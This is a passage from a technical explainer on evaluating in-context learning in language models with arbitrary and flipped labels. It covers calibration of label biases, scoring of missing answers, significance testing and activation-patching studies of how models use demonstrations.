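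Arbitrary labels can also differ in length. Suppose the first label is one token with a probability of 0.5, and the second is three tokens with a probability of 0.7 each. The second label's probability is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so it scores lower than the first even though each of its tokens is more probable. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a correction that treats the whole label as a unit, which is unnecessary when every label is a single token.

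### Three biases and a correction

Language models are usually biased towards one of two labels, even when both are single tokens. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found three biases in GPT-3 that favour one label regardless of the input.

Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to favour labels that appear often in the prompt. In a test of factual recall with four demonstrations, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the demonstrated answers, but a repeat was correct for only 24.7% of the questions.

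Recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the bias towards the most frequent label. When the prompt contained three positive film-review phrases followed by one negative phrase, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new phrases negative.

Common-token bias is a model's tendency to favour words that were frequent in pretraining. On a dataset with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The bias also affects arbitrary labels, since "bar" is an everyday word and "foo" mostly appears in programming.

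Zhao and colleagues noticed that the biases mostly shift all the probabilities in one direction. With one of their sentiment prompts, the model labeled nearly every phrase positive. Raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy, so the model was separating the classes well and only the threshold was wrong.

Finding the best threshold normally takes labelled data. Contextual calibration instead estimates how far the model's bias shifts the threshold, using the model's output on a content-free input, such as "N/A", placed after the same demonstrations. An unbiased model should give both labels 50% on this input. The tester divides each label's probability on a real input by its probability on the content-free one, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

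| | foo | bar |
|---|---|---|
| Blank input | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Test input | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Test divided by blank | 0.857 | 1.333 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The answer changes from foo to bar. The model gives foo 0.60 for this input, but it gives foo 0.70 when there is nothing to judge, so the input counts as evidence for bar. In effect, the threshold for foo rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

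This is the same division as in Holtzman and colleagues' correction, but the denominator uses a different neutral text. For a fixed pair of labels, the two methods differ only in how they estimate the model's starting preference.

Calibration helped weak models and prompts with few demonstrations most. On news topics without demonstrations, it raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%. On SST2 with eight demonstrations, it raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.0% to 82.0%. The largest model did not improve there, going from 95.6% to 95.3%, because a better threshold does not help a model that already separates the classes by a wide margin.

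The choice of blank input also affects accuracy. On SST2 with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% before calibration. Calibration raised it to 69.1% with "the" as the blank input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Averaging over "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string gave 79.0%, and Zhao and colleagues used that average throughout.

A stripped prompt is a further reason to try several blank inputs. A model that has taken foo to mean "short phrase" should confidently label an empty string foo, and the tester would mistake this for a bias and remove it. Batch calibration is an alternative that needs no blank input. It subtracts the average log-odds over all test items, which pushes the answers towards an even split. It therefore suits a test with balanced classes but would do harm if 90% of the items really were foo. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context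 Learning* (2026) uses the method to locate a bias and doesn't recommend it as a fix for deployed systems.

The tester should use the same calibration method in every condition and report the uncalibrated scores too. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of label names could come from the calibration.

### What calibration cannot repair

Moving a threshold helps only if the model gives foo inputs higher odds of "foo" than it gives bar inputs, because no threshold can separate inputs that have the same odds.

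It also fails when the odds run the wrong way. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with a two-class model that is right 30% of the time because it tends to favour the wrong label. The best threshold gets it only to 50%. Their own method also fits a slope:

new log-odds = w × old log-odds + b

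Contextual calibration keeps w at 1 and changes only b. Fitting w as well allows it to be negative, which reverses every preference. The method that fits both needs no extra data. It leaves out some of the demonstrations, has the model label them, and compares the model's answers with the labels given in the prompt. With eight demonstrations, this raised a Qwen model's accuracy on a five-class sentiment task from about 25% to 44%.

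Fitting w to the demonstrations is a sensible way to build a classifier, but it can make a test score misleading. If the demonstrations label praise "negative" and the model ignores those flipped labels and still calls praise "positive", the fitted w would be negative and would reverse the model's answers. The model would then score as if it followed the flipped labels, although only the fitting step had learned them.

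A more even spread of answers doesn't prove a repair either. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* studies models that give nearly every input the same label. It counts a case as repaired when between 20% and 80% of the answers are positive after calibration, so random guessing would pass. This criterion suits a study of collapse, but a test for learning must also measure accuracy.

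Finally, *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that calibration methods need a known list of labels to compare. They therefore can't be used when the answer is free text, such as a reformatted date.

### Answers without a label

With generation scoring, some answers will contain no label. The tester can count them as wrong, drop them, or report them separately. Here are the results for two invented models on 200 items.

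| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 120 | 130 |
| Wrong label | 40 | 60 |
| No label | 40 | 10 |
| Accuracy, no label counted as wrong | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy, no label dropped | 75.0% | 68.4% |

B is ahead by the first rule and A by the second. Neither rule is wrong, since someone who needs a working classifier cares about the first and someone who asks what the model has learned may care more about the second. But dropping answers also changes the test, because the model may fail to answer precisely on the hard items. The safest report gives the share of answers with a label and the accuracy among those, from which a reader can work out the rest:

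accuracy over all items = share with a label × accuracy among those

If answers without a label count as wrong, guessing between two labels can score below 50% (40% when a fifth of the answers have no label), so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has the mapping backwards. A result from Wei and colleagues is probably an example. One version of Flan-PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored 32% on 100 sentences that it had to sort into subjective and objective using arbitrary labels. The prompt contained the question "Is the following sentence subjective or objective?", and a natural reply is "subjective", which wasn't one of the labels.

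Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured format effects and missing answers on the same outputs to see how much of the effect comes from missing answers. Four instruction-tuned models answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks under five formats, five times each, which makes 140,000 answers. The formats ranged from a bare answer to strict JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data. Mehta marked an answer wrong if the program couldn't read it. The table gives the gap between the best and worst formats in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

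| Model | Spread in accuracy | Spread in readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4's accuracy under the JSON format was 0.7%, and the scoring program could read only 2.8% of its answers. In 85.3% of cases, the model began its answer with code-block markers, which the prompt forbade. A more tolerant program might have recovered many of the answers, so the 0.7% is not a reliable measure of how well the model could do the task.

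Mehta also fitted a regression with controls for model, task and format, in which a 10-point fall in readable answers went with an 8.2-point fall in accuracy. The scoring rule counts every unreadable answer as wrong, which weakens this evidence. If a model is right on 82% of its readable answers, losing 10 points of them automatically lowers its accuracy by 8.2 points. The spreads still show that, for Phi-4 and Gemma, accuracy under the worst format is a poor measure of the model's knowledge. Qwen's small spread can't come from readability, but with 200 questions per benchmark it may be mostly due to chance.

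A limit on output length can also cause missing labels. Mehta allowed 24 tokens, even for a format that asked for reasoning before the answer, so some outputs may have ended before reaching the label. A tester should check how many outputs hit the limit before attributing missing labels to the model.

### Flipped labels: which way the score runs

Two 2023 papers from Google, with several authors in common, score flipped-label tests in opposite directions. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (March 2023) flips the labels in the demonstrations but not in the test items, so a model that follows the demonstrations perfectly scores 0%. In their May 2023 paper on symbol tuning, Wei and colleagues flipped the test labels as well, so the same model would score 100%.

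The two papers' scores are easy to misread because similar numbers can mean opposite things. In the March paper, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 22.5% with every demonstration flipped, which means it mostly followed the demonstrations. Flan-PaLM with 540 billion parameters scored 20.7% in the May paper because it mostly ignored them.

For two classes, subtracting a score from 100 converts it to the other convention, but only if every answer contains one of the two labels. The last row below shows why.

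| Answers on 100 reviews | True test labels | Flipped test labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90 follow the demonstrations, 10 the usual meaning | 10% | 90% |
| 10 follow the demonstrations, 90 the usual meaning | 90% | 10% |
| 60 follow the demonstrations, 30 the usual meaning, 10 have no label | 30% | 60% |

Reporting the three counts directly avoids the confusion.

The "semantic override rate" in Krishna Kumar's November 2025 study is also misleading. It is zero for any model because it requires one answer to match two different labels. The paper's introduction instead describes the rate as the share of answers that are correct under the flipped mapping. That would be a sensible measure, and the study's other figures provide it.

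The models wrote up to three tokens after each review, and a program matched the first word to a label. Krishna Kumar dropped answers that matched no label, repeated the test with five random seeds, and reported agreement with the true label and with the flipped label separately. On SST2, with eight demonstrations with flipped labels and the usual instruction in the prompt, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label 52.6% of the time and the true label 47.4%.

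For the five two-class datasets, one can calculate how much the demonstrations changed the model's answers, because without demonstrations its agreement with the flipped labels is 100 minus its ordinary accuracy.

| Dataset | Agreement with flipped labels, no demonstrations | With eight flipped demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SST2, film phrases | 9.6% | 52.6% |
| IMDB, full film reviews | 7.6% | 51.6% |
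| ETHOS, hate speech | 33.6% | 46.3% |
| MRPC, paraphrased sentences | 30.8% | 55.3% |
| QQP, duplicate questions | 59.4% | 28.4% |

On the two film datasets, eight demonstrations lowered the model's agreement with its instruction by more than 40 points, even though the headline figure was zero. This doesn't show that the model learned the flipped mapping, because a model that was confused and guessing would also end up near 50%. To tell the difference, a tester could use each set of demonstrations for many reviews. Agreement near 90% with some sets and 10% with others would mean that the model switches between the two readings, while 50% with every set would suggest guessing.

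On the duplicate questions, the flipped demonstrations moved the model's answers towards the true labels. Its accuracy without demonstrations was 40.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it may have been giving one label far too often. Demonstrations can correct such a preference even when their labels are wrong.

AG News has four classes, so an answer can match neither the true label nor the flipped one. With flipped demonstrations, 43.9% of the answers matched the true label, 20.8% matched the flipped label, and 35.3% matched neither. The demonstrations disrupted the usual mapping more than they taught a new one.

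Without demonstrations, 12.2% of the answers on IMDB contained no recognisable label and were dropped. The reported accuracy of 92.4% covers only the remaining answers. It would be about 81% if the dropped answers counted as wrong.

### How large a difference has to be

Many results on stripped prompts are averages over several small tests. Wei and colleagues used eleven tasks with at most 100 items each. If the items are independent, the standard error of the average is

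SE = (1/11) × √(sum over tasks of p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy on a task and n is its number of items. With 100 items in every task, this gives 1.3 points at 75% accuracy and 1.5 points at 50%. The real tests were smaller. Only two tasks had 100 items, five had 50, and the total was 704. With those sizes, the standard error is 1.7 points at 75% and 1.9 at 50%.

When every item uses the same template, differences between templates add to this error. For prompts without an instruction, Wei and colleagues picked each prompt's format at random, so their figure already includes some of that variation.

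When two models are compared, both averages have a standard error. On fully stripped prompts, Flan-PaLM with 62 billion parameters averaged 50.5%, and a version with more pretraining averaged 51.0%. If the errors in the two averages are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.7 points, and its 95% interval extends more than 5 points on each side. The half-point difference is therefore too small to show which model is better, and even a difference of two or three points would be.

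Pairing the answers can make the same number of items go much further. Suppose two conditions use the same 704 items and give the same verdict, right or wrong, on 664 of them. Of the other 40, the first condition gets 27 right and the second gets 13. The difference in accuracy is 14/704, or 2.0 points. Treated as two separate samples with accuracies near 60%, the results would have a standard error of 2.6 points for this difference. The paired standard error is

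√(27 + 13 − 14²/704) / 704 = 0.9 points

McNemar's test uses the same 40 items. If the two conditions were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 27 to 13 would occur about 4% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues use this test together with a paired bootstrap, which redraws the items 10,000 times and recomputes the difference each time. They estimate that with 500 items, the 95% interval for a single accuracy near 50% is about 4.4 points either way, so even with that many items, testers need a paired comparison to detect a two-point difference. Testers should therefore save the answer to every item along with the averages.

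## What models do when instructions and label names are removed

The broadest test of arbitrary and flipped labels is still *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, a Google paper from March 2023. Its seven classification tasks include classifying the sentiment of film-review phrases (SST2), detecting hate speech, identifying duplicate questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another (entailment). It tests three model families from OpenAI (GPT-3, the instruction-tuned InstructGPT, and the code model Codex) and two from Google (PaLM, with 8, 62 or 540 billion parameters, and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM).

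Most prompts contained 16 demonstrations per class. The template had only the words "Input" and "Output", so nothing named the task once the label names were gone. Each task had 100 test items, each with its own set of demonstrations.

### Arbitrary labels

When the label names were replaced with "Foo" and "Bar", the small models lost much of their accuracy and the largest models lost very little. Larger models also gained more from extra demonstrations. The main exception was the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, which lost more accuracy than the smaller GPT-3 models on many tasks. The March paper counts it as a "small" model because it behaved like one, which makes the link with size look more consistent than it was.

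On some tasks, larger models did much better than smaller ones. With eight demonstrations per class, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B did no better than chance on entailment, while PaLM-540B did well above chance. The two smaller Codex models scored close to chance on both entailment and hate speech, and the largest scored over 80% on each. PaLM improved on hate speech at a much smaller size than on entailment, between 8 and 62 billion parameters. On film phrases, financial news, question types and subjective sentences, even small models beat chance without many demonstrations.

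The largest Codex model did about equally well whether the arbitrary labels were numbers, letters or names of fruit, and swapping the labels between classes usually made little difference. On two further tasks, it did not clearly beat guessing with any labels, even the natural ones, and the researchers left these tasks out of the other experiments. The results therefore come from tasks that the model could already do with label names.

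Another experiment kept the arbitrary labels but replaced each word in the inputs with another word from the same prompt. Once every word had changed, even PaLM-540B and the largest Codex model performed no better than guessing on almost every task. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports a similar limit in later models. In one of its experiments, the labels depended on an arbitrary direction in the model's internal activity, so they followed a rule unrelated to the texts' meaning. Accuracy dropped almost to the level of always giving the most common label, and Llama-3.1-70B did no better. Models seem to learn a new name for a familiar distinction far more easily than they learn a new distinction, as Pan and colleagues had warned might be the case.

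Newer small models can also learn arbitrary label names. The small base models that Gao and Gao tested usually chose the right label when the labels were foo and bar, with odds of about 6 to 1 in its favour. When the labels were the concept's own words, such as "animal" and "food", the margin in favour of the right label tripled to about 5 nats, or odds of roughly 150 to 1 or better.

### Flipped labels

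For the flipped-label test, the researchers left out the one task with more than two classes. In this paper, a low score means the model followed the demonstrations. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from an average accuracy of 90.3% with correct demonstrations to 22.5% with every label flipped. A model that reversed all its answers would have fallen 80.6 points, to 9.7%. The actual fall was 67.8 points, or 84% of that. PaLM's accuracy fell to as low as 31%, while the accuracy of small models barely changed.

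The GPT-3 models ended up near 50%. The paper interprets this to mean that they could stop using the usual meaning of the labels but not reverse it. For the largest GPT-3, this is partly a floor effect, because it was only guessing on duplicate questions and entailment even with correct demonstrations, and flipping the labels can't reverse guesses.

Flipped labels are harder than arbitrary ones, especially for medium-sized models. With foo and bar as labels, text-curie-001, a mid-sized InstructGPT model, got 94% of the film phrases right. With flipped labels, its answers matched the new labels only about 20% of the time. It could learn a new label from 32 demonstrations but still kept to the old meaning of "positive". When classifying sentences as subjective or objective, however, every model moved towards the flipped labels, including the small ones. The paper does not explain this difference.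 Perhaps pretraining ties "subjective" and "objective" less firmly to particular sentences than it ties "positive" to praise.

### The effect of instruction tuning

PaLM and Flan-PaLM allow a fair comparison because they share the same pretraining. With arbitrary labels, Flan-PaLM-8B scored 9.6 points higher on average than PaLM-8B and nearly matched PaLM-62B. Depending on the task, the tuned 8B model ranged from 28 points ahead of PaLM-8B on film phrases to 23 points behind on subjective sentences.

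With flipped labels, instruction tuning had the opposite effect. No Flan-PaLM model scored below 50% on average, so none followed the demonstrations more often than the labels' usual meaning. This is consistent with how instruction tuning works. Training on many prompts with demonstrations should help the model pick up a mapping, but the labels in those prompts always have their normal meaning. Wei and colleagues found the same weakness in Flan-PaLM two months later on different tasks.

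Instruction tuning may not always weaken a model's ability to follow flipped labels, because text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and followed them well. The researchers could not compare it with an untuned counterpart, since OpenAI had not said which base model it came from. The evidence that tuning weakens this ability therefore comes mainly from one family of models from 2022.

Results for instruction-tuned models can also depend on the prompt format. In Liu's experiments with plain-text prompts, these models scored 52 to 87 points lower when all the demonstrations had the same label than when the labels were balanced. Using chat format cut the loss to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, though the effect varied between model families. Test reports should therefore include the prompt format.

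### Removing one cue or both

In a May 2023 paper, Wei and colleagues tested prompts on eleven tasks, with four demonstrations per class, in all four combinations of including or removing the instructions and the label names. The table gives Flan-PaLM's average accuracy before symbol tuning. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| Flan-PaLM | Both cues | No instruction | No label names | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
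| 8B | 63.9 | 61.6 | 42.4 | 44.2 |
| 62B | 74.3 | 70.0 | 57.0 | 50.5 |
| 62B, longer pretraining | 77.3 | 70.3 | 56.3 | 51.0 |
| 540B | 82.2 | 77.4 | 70.7 | 58.1 |

For the 540B model, the losses are:

- without the instruction: 82.2 − 77.4 = 4.8 points
- without the label names: 82.2 − 70.7 = 11.5 points
- without either: 82.2 − 58.1 = 24.1 points

The two separate losses add up to 16.3 points, but removing both cues lowers the score by 7.8 points more than that. This statistical interaction occurs because the cues overlap. Removing the instruction lowers the score by only 4.8 points when the label names are present, but by 12.6 points when they are absent. Adding the separate losses would therefore miss about a third of the combined loss.

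The same calculation gives an extra loss of 2.2 points for the 62B model, −1.7 for the version with longer pretraining and −4.1 for the 8B model. Without label names, the 8B model was already at the guessing level of 42.4%, so it had no above-chance accuracy left to lose when the instruction was removed too. The lower figures therefore don't rule out overlap between the cues for smaller models.

The interaction is also imprecise because it combines four averages, each with its own error. With 704 test items, and assuming independent errors, its standard error is about 3.4 points for the 540B model, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 1 to 14 points. The other three values are all compatible with zero. The overlap makes sense and probably exists in other models, but the estimate of its size comes from a single result on an old model.

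Larger models kept much more of their advantage over guessing when instructions and label names were both removed. The 540B model scored 39.8 points above guessing with the full prompt and 15.7 points above it without them, so it kept 39% of its advantage. The 62B model kept 25% and the 8B model kept 8%.

These losses should not be compared directly with those in the March paper, where the largest models lost little when foo and bar replaced the label names. The March prompts had 16 demonstrations per class and the May prompts had four, so we can't infer much from the May score of 58.1% about how the model would do with 16. Only one task, subjective sentences, appears in both papers. For the May tests, the researchers also picked tasks that Flan-PaLM had not seen during instruction tuning.

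*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* tested newer models, the Gemma-2 series from 2024, on the same eleven tasks, with label names but no instruction. They scored 74.9% with 2 billion parameters, 82.1% with 9 billion and 82.5% with 27 billion. The paper compares these scores with Flan-PaLM-540B's 82.2%, but that model was given an instruction. Without one, Flan-PaLM-540B scored 77.4%, so the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 did better than a model 60 times its size. Its lead is somewhat overstated, because the paper reports the best result from six different numbers of demonstrations. The prompts included label names, so the scores don't show how Gemma-2 would do with arbitrary labels.

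### Many demonstrations

Early models could read only short prompts, but newer ones have room for hundreds of demonstrations. Agarwal and colleagues studied what the extra demonstrations add in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). In later papers, Liu cites this work as evidence that many demonstrations can overcome a model's biases, while Krishna Kumar cites it as evidence that smaller models still struggle with flipped labels after hundreds of demonstrations.

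Both could be right, since the benefit varies a lot between models. One of the 2024 tasks gives the model a string of 20 binary digits and asks for "Even" or "Odd" at each position. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* repeated this task and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro got the whole sequence right about 20% of the time after 100 demonstrations, while Gemma-2 27B struggled to reach 2% even after 300.

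Another of the 2024 tasks permutes the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on financial news. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model did come to use the permuted labels, but it needed many more demonstrations than it needed to take on a persona, such as answering questions as a narcissist would. They describe the change with a formula for the odds that the model favours the new behaviour over its usual one:

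log odds = log prior odds + γ × N^(1 − α)

N is the number of demonstrations and γ is the weight the model gives them. If α is between 0 and 1, each demonstration adds less than the one before. The prior odds are the odds before any demonstrations. As an invented example, suppose the prior odds of the flipped meaning are 1 to 1,000 and α is 0.5. The table shows the probability of the flipped meaning for two values of γ.

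| Demonstrations | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 22% |
| 32 | 22% | 99% |
| 128 | 99% | almost 100% |

With γ = 1, a tester who stopped at eight demonstrations would conclude that the model can't follow flipped labels, although it does so almost every time after 128. The formula's predictions for the flipped financial labels correlated at 0.96 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. That figure also covers an intervention on the model's internal activity, so it doesn't test the demonstration curve alone.

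Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, saw a similar change when they had Mistral-7B-Instruct sort online texts into illicit promotion and harmless content. With fewer than 16 demonstrations, the model did best with the normal labels and poorly with flipped or arbitrary ones. From 32 demonstrations on, it performed about the same with all three kinds of label. The 2023 results suggested that only models much larger than this 7-billion-parameter one could do that.

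Two details of the experiment limit that conclusion. The researchers also tested the model without demonstrations, so the prompt must have indicated the task in some other way. They had also found that demonstrations similar to the query work best. If they used similar demonstrations here, copying from them could explain much of the result.

On a version with 13 categories, arbitrary labels did worse than the normal ones at every number of demonstrations. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning so many meaningless names. The small number of demonstrations per category may matter as much. With two categories, 32 demonstrations give 16 per category, but with 13 categories, even 128 give fewer than ten.

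Written reasoning in the demonstrations may make it easier for models to learn flipped labels. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with puzzles about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it. Each demonstration worked through a puzzle correctly and then gave the opposite answer. Four or five demonstrations hardly affected accuracy, but as the number grew towards 40, accuracy fell sharply and an 8-billion-parameter model began to flip its own answers. The researchers present this as a counterexample to the claim that small models can't learn flipped labels. But this task is easier than film reviews with bare labels, because the reasoning in each demonstration gives the true answer just before the reversal, so the model only has to copy the reversal.

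### Other architectures

All the models discussed so far are transformers, which use attention to draw on earlier parts of the prompt. State-space models such as Mamba instead update a running summary as they process the prompt, and hybrids combine the two methods. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* compared seven models of all three kinds, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 16 datasets that require understanding a text. The researchers consistently replaced each correct label with a wrong one, in both the demonstrations and the test items.

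Every model's answers matched the new labels more often after demonstrations than before. Models that rely on attention gained most as the number of demonstrations rose. Mamba2 and the hybrid Zamba2, which had barely benefited from correct demonstrations, also improved with flipped ones.

The researchers conclude that all the models can learn unfamiliar associations from the prompt. But they measured the gain against performance without demonstrations, where a model that knows the task will mostly give the normal label and be marked wrong. On a two-class task, a rise from 20% to 50% agreement with the flipped labels could just mean that the model started guessing. Mamba2 and Zamba2 fit this explanation well, since models that learn from demonstrations should also gain from correct ones. The experiment is good evidence that flipped demonstrations influence all three architectures, but weaker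 evidence that all three learn the new mapping.

### Does the ability emerge with size?

The March paper describes learning arbitrary labels and following flipped ones as emergent abilities, meaning that small models lack them and large enough models have them. The entailment results are the best evidence for this, because PaLM's three sizes had the same training data and procedure, and only the largest beat guessing.

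The easy tasks don't fit the claim. With foo and bar as labels, the smallest InstructGPT model, text-ada-001, classified 80% of the film phrases correctly. The next two sizes scored 91% and 94%, and the largest model in that comparison scored 93%, so larger models had little room to improve.

The smaller models did much worse when the researchers took the demonstrations from another collection of film reviews, Rotten Tomatoes, and kept the SST2 test phrases. Accuracy fell from 80% to 44% for text-ada-001 and from 91% to 61% for the next size up, while the two larger models still scored 90% and 92%. The smaller models may have relied on something closer to matching similar phrases than to telling praise from complaint. Model size therefore did affect accuracy on film phrases, but the ordinary test was too easy to reveal the effect.

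In one test, each input was a list of whole numbers, and its label depended on whether a hidden weighted sum of them exceeded a threshold. With 16 numbers per list, the largest Codex model scored 19 points above chance, and the smaller ones at most 9. But PaLM's three sizes did about equally well on lists of up to eight numbers. The paper concludes that something other than size must explain the Codex result. None of the models beat a standard statistical classifier.

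The design of the test can also produce an apparent jump. In the invented example above, doubling γ raises the probability of following flipped labels from 22% to 99% at 32 demonstrations, the number used in the March prompts for two-class tasks. A gradual improvement in how much a model learns from each demonstration would then look like a sudden new ability, though the weaker model would show the same ability with a longer prompt. Bigelow and colleagues saw something similar on the persona tasks, where Llama-3.1-70B changed its behaviour after a few demonstrations and the smaller models often needed more.

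The later results with small models make a fixed size threshold unlikely. Larger models learn from fewer demonstrations and handle harder distinctions, but training also matters. A model with 4 to 8 billion parameters can now learn arbitrary labels on simple tasks. Later work gives weaker support to the entailment result, because most of the recent successes with small models involve two classes that are easy to tell apart.

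### Reasoning models and the newest models

Early evidence gives little reason to expect that reasoning at length before answering helps models with stripped prompts, although in principle it could let them write down a rule and check it against each demonstration. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, asked models to infer hidden rules from a few examples, and reasoning models often did worse than ordinary ones. The researchers trace the errors to steps that split the problem badly, solve a part incorrectly or sum up the answer wrongly, and mistakes grow from step to step. Better-structured reasoning improved accuracy without retraining. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) found that reasoning models used 40 times as many tokens on in-context learning tasks and did no better than standard models that answered directly.

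Both papers date from spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, and neither result specifically concerns flipped or arbitrary labels. In December 2025, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* also reported that reasoning did not help Qwen3 models, but that result covers only five tasks and models of at most 30 billion parameters.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) ran a related test with images, giving Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 models pictures that contradict what they had learned about the world. Without demonstrations, the models often gave almost no probability to the right number when asked to count things in these pictures. Sixteen demonstrations raised that probability substantially and left answers about normal pictures largely unchanged. A few demonstrations can therefore override a strong expectation in current models.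 This counting task is still easier than following flipped labels, because the right answer is visible in the picture and the words keep their usual meaning.

Recent tests with flipped or arbitrary labels mostly use open-weight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, and none seems to cover the strongest models of 2026. Those models probably do much better than Flan-PaLM did on the fully stripped prompts, but we can't infer their scores from the 2023 results. Tests of these models should include runs with reasoning on and off where the model allows both. Runs with reasoning on should use generation scoring, because the label probabilities right after the prompt reflect the model's answer before it has reasoned.

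## Looking inside the model for how it used the demonstrations

Accuracy tests like those of Pan and colleagues don't show how a model labels film phrases correctly with "foo" and "bar". The model could have worked out a new rule, copied the label of the most similar demonstration, or recognised sentiment and attached the two new names to it.

To study how a model used the demonstrations, researchers change its internal activity and measure the effect on its answer. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and replace an activation in one run with the matching activation from the other. The residual stream is the list of numbers the model keeps for each token, which every layer adds to. An attention head is a component of a layer that selects earlier tokens and copies information from them into the current token's residual stream.

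If the patch changes the answer, the model was using something in that activation. Linear probes like those of Pecher and colleagues can only show that the information is present. Patching needs controls because almost any change may disturb a model. As controls, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) repeats its patches on random heads outside the suspected mechanism, and with activations from a prompt that has the same rule but different tokens. An effect counts only if it is larger than the effects in both controls.

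### A lookup inside the prompt

In November 2026, Gao and Gao used patching to trace how base models handle arbitrary labels when the prompt has no instruction. They worked mainly on Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, and repeated many of the experiments on SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their prompts have the same form as the film example with arbitrary labels, where the four labels are, in order, foo, bar, foo, bar and the query is "not-so-funny".

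Applied to that prompt, the mechanism they found in Qwen3-4B works as follows.

1. Each label token carries its own identity. In layers 10 to 23, about twenty heads add the class of the phrase before it, so the first "foo" now holds both "foo" and "praise".
2. At the last arrow, the model computes the class of "not-so-funny", which is complaint. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 do much of this work.
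3. About ninety heads in the upper layers, the readers, compare that class with the class stored at each label and copy the labels that match. Here both matches are "bar".
4. The lookup opens only if some label has appeared more than once. Otherwise the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful.
5. About two dozen heads push down the most recent label. In this prompt that is "bar", so they work against the right answer.

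The model therefore learns from the four lines which label goes with which class, but it must already be able to tell the classes apart. It never learned labels that depended on whether a number was odd or even, or on the third letter of a word, however many demonstrations the prompt had. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class information into the model by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. The lookup is task learning by Pan and colleagues' definition, because changing the pairs changes the answer. But the classes come from pretraining, as Pan and colleagues suspected. Before testing a model on an unusual distinction, it may be worth training a probe to check whether the model represents it.

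### Testing each step

Gao and Gao measure effects on the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label, in nats. A margin of 2 nats means odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the right label.

A head computes a key and a value for every earlier token. The key determines how much attention the token gets, and the value is what the head copies. They used this distinction to separate the two things a label token stores. Swapping foo and bar throughout the prompt moved the margin by 7.18 nats towards the other label. Patching the keys and values of the label tokens in every layer reproduced this shift exactly, but it would do so even in an untrained transformer, because the two prompts differ only at those tokens. Partial patches are more informative. In the eight readers that matched classes most sharply, the values accounted for 2.16 nats of the shift, while the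 keys moved the margin 0.56 nats the other way.

Next they kept the labels and changed one sentence so that "foo" followed a complaint. The keys of the same eight heads lowered the margin by 0.55 nats, and the values had little effect. The values therefore carry the label's identity, while the keys carry the class of the sentence.

The table gives the average change in Qwen3-4B's margin for this and other interventions. Removing a head meant replacing its output with its average output.

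| Intervention | Change in nats | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | Sentence of the same class: +0.08 |
| Patch the two query heads from a prompt whose query has the other class | −0.53 | Random pairs: less than 0.05 |
| Remove 20 readers | −0.74 | 20 random heads: +0.02 |
| Remove the 24 heads that push down the latest label | +1.39 | 24 random heads: +0.22 |
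| Add the repeat signal when no label repeats, at normal and double strength | +0.25, +0.78 | Random direction: −0.08, −0.34 |

Gao and Gao take the first control to mean that only the class of a sentence affects the answer. If so, the model isn't simply copying from the most similar demonstration. But the control is an average, and it could be near zero because shifts in opposite directions on individual prompts cancel out.

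Removing the 24 suppressing heads nearly triples the margin, but it also leaves the model biased towards whichever label came last. These heads seem to counteract the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3.

No single head matters much. The largest effect of removing one was 0.14 nats. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. This limit on output strength only partly explains why there are so many readers. Removing seventeen of the twenty strongest readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats, and amplifying the other three fourfold recovered only about half of that loss.

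### Why repeated labels matter

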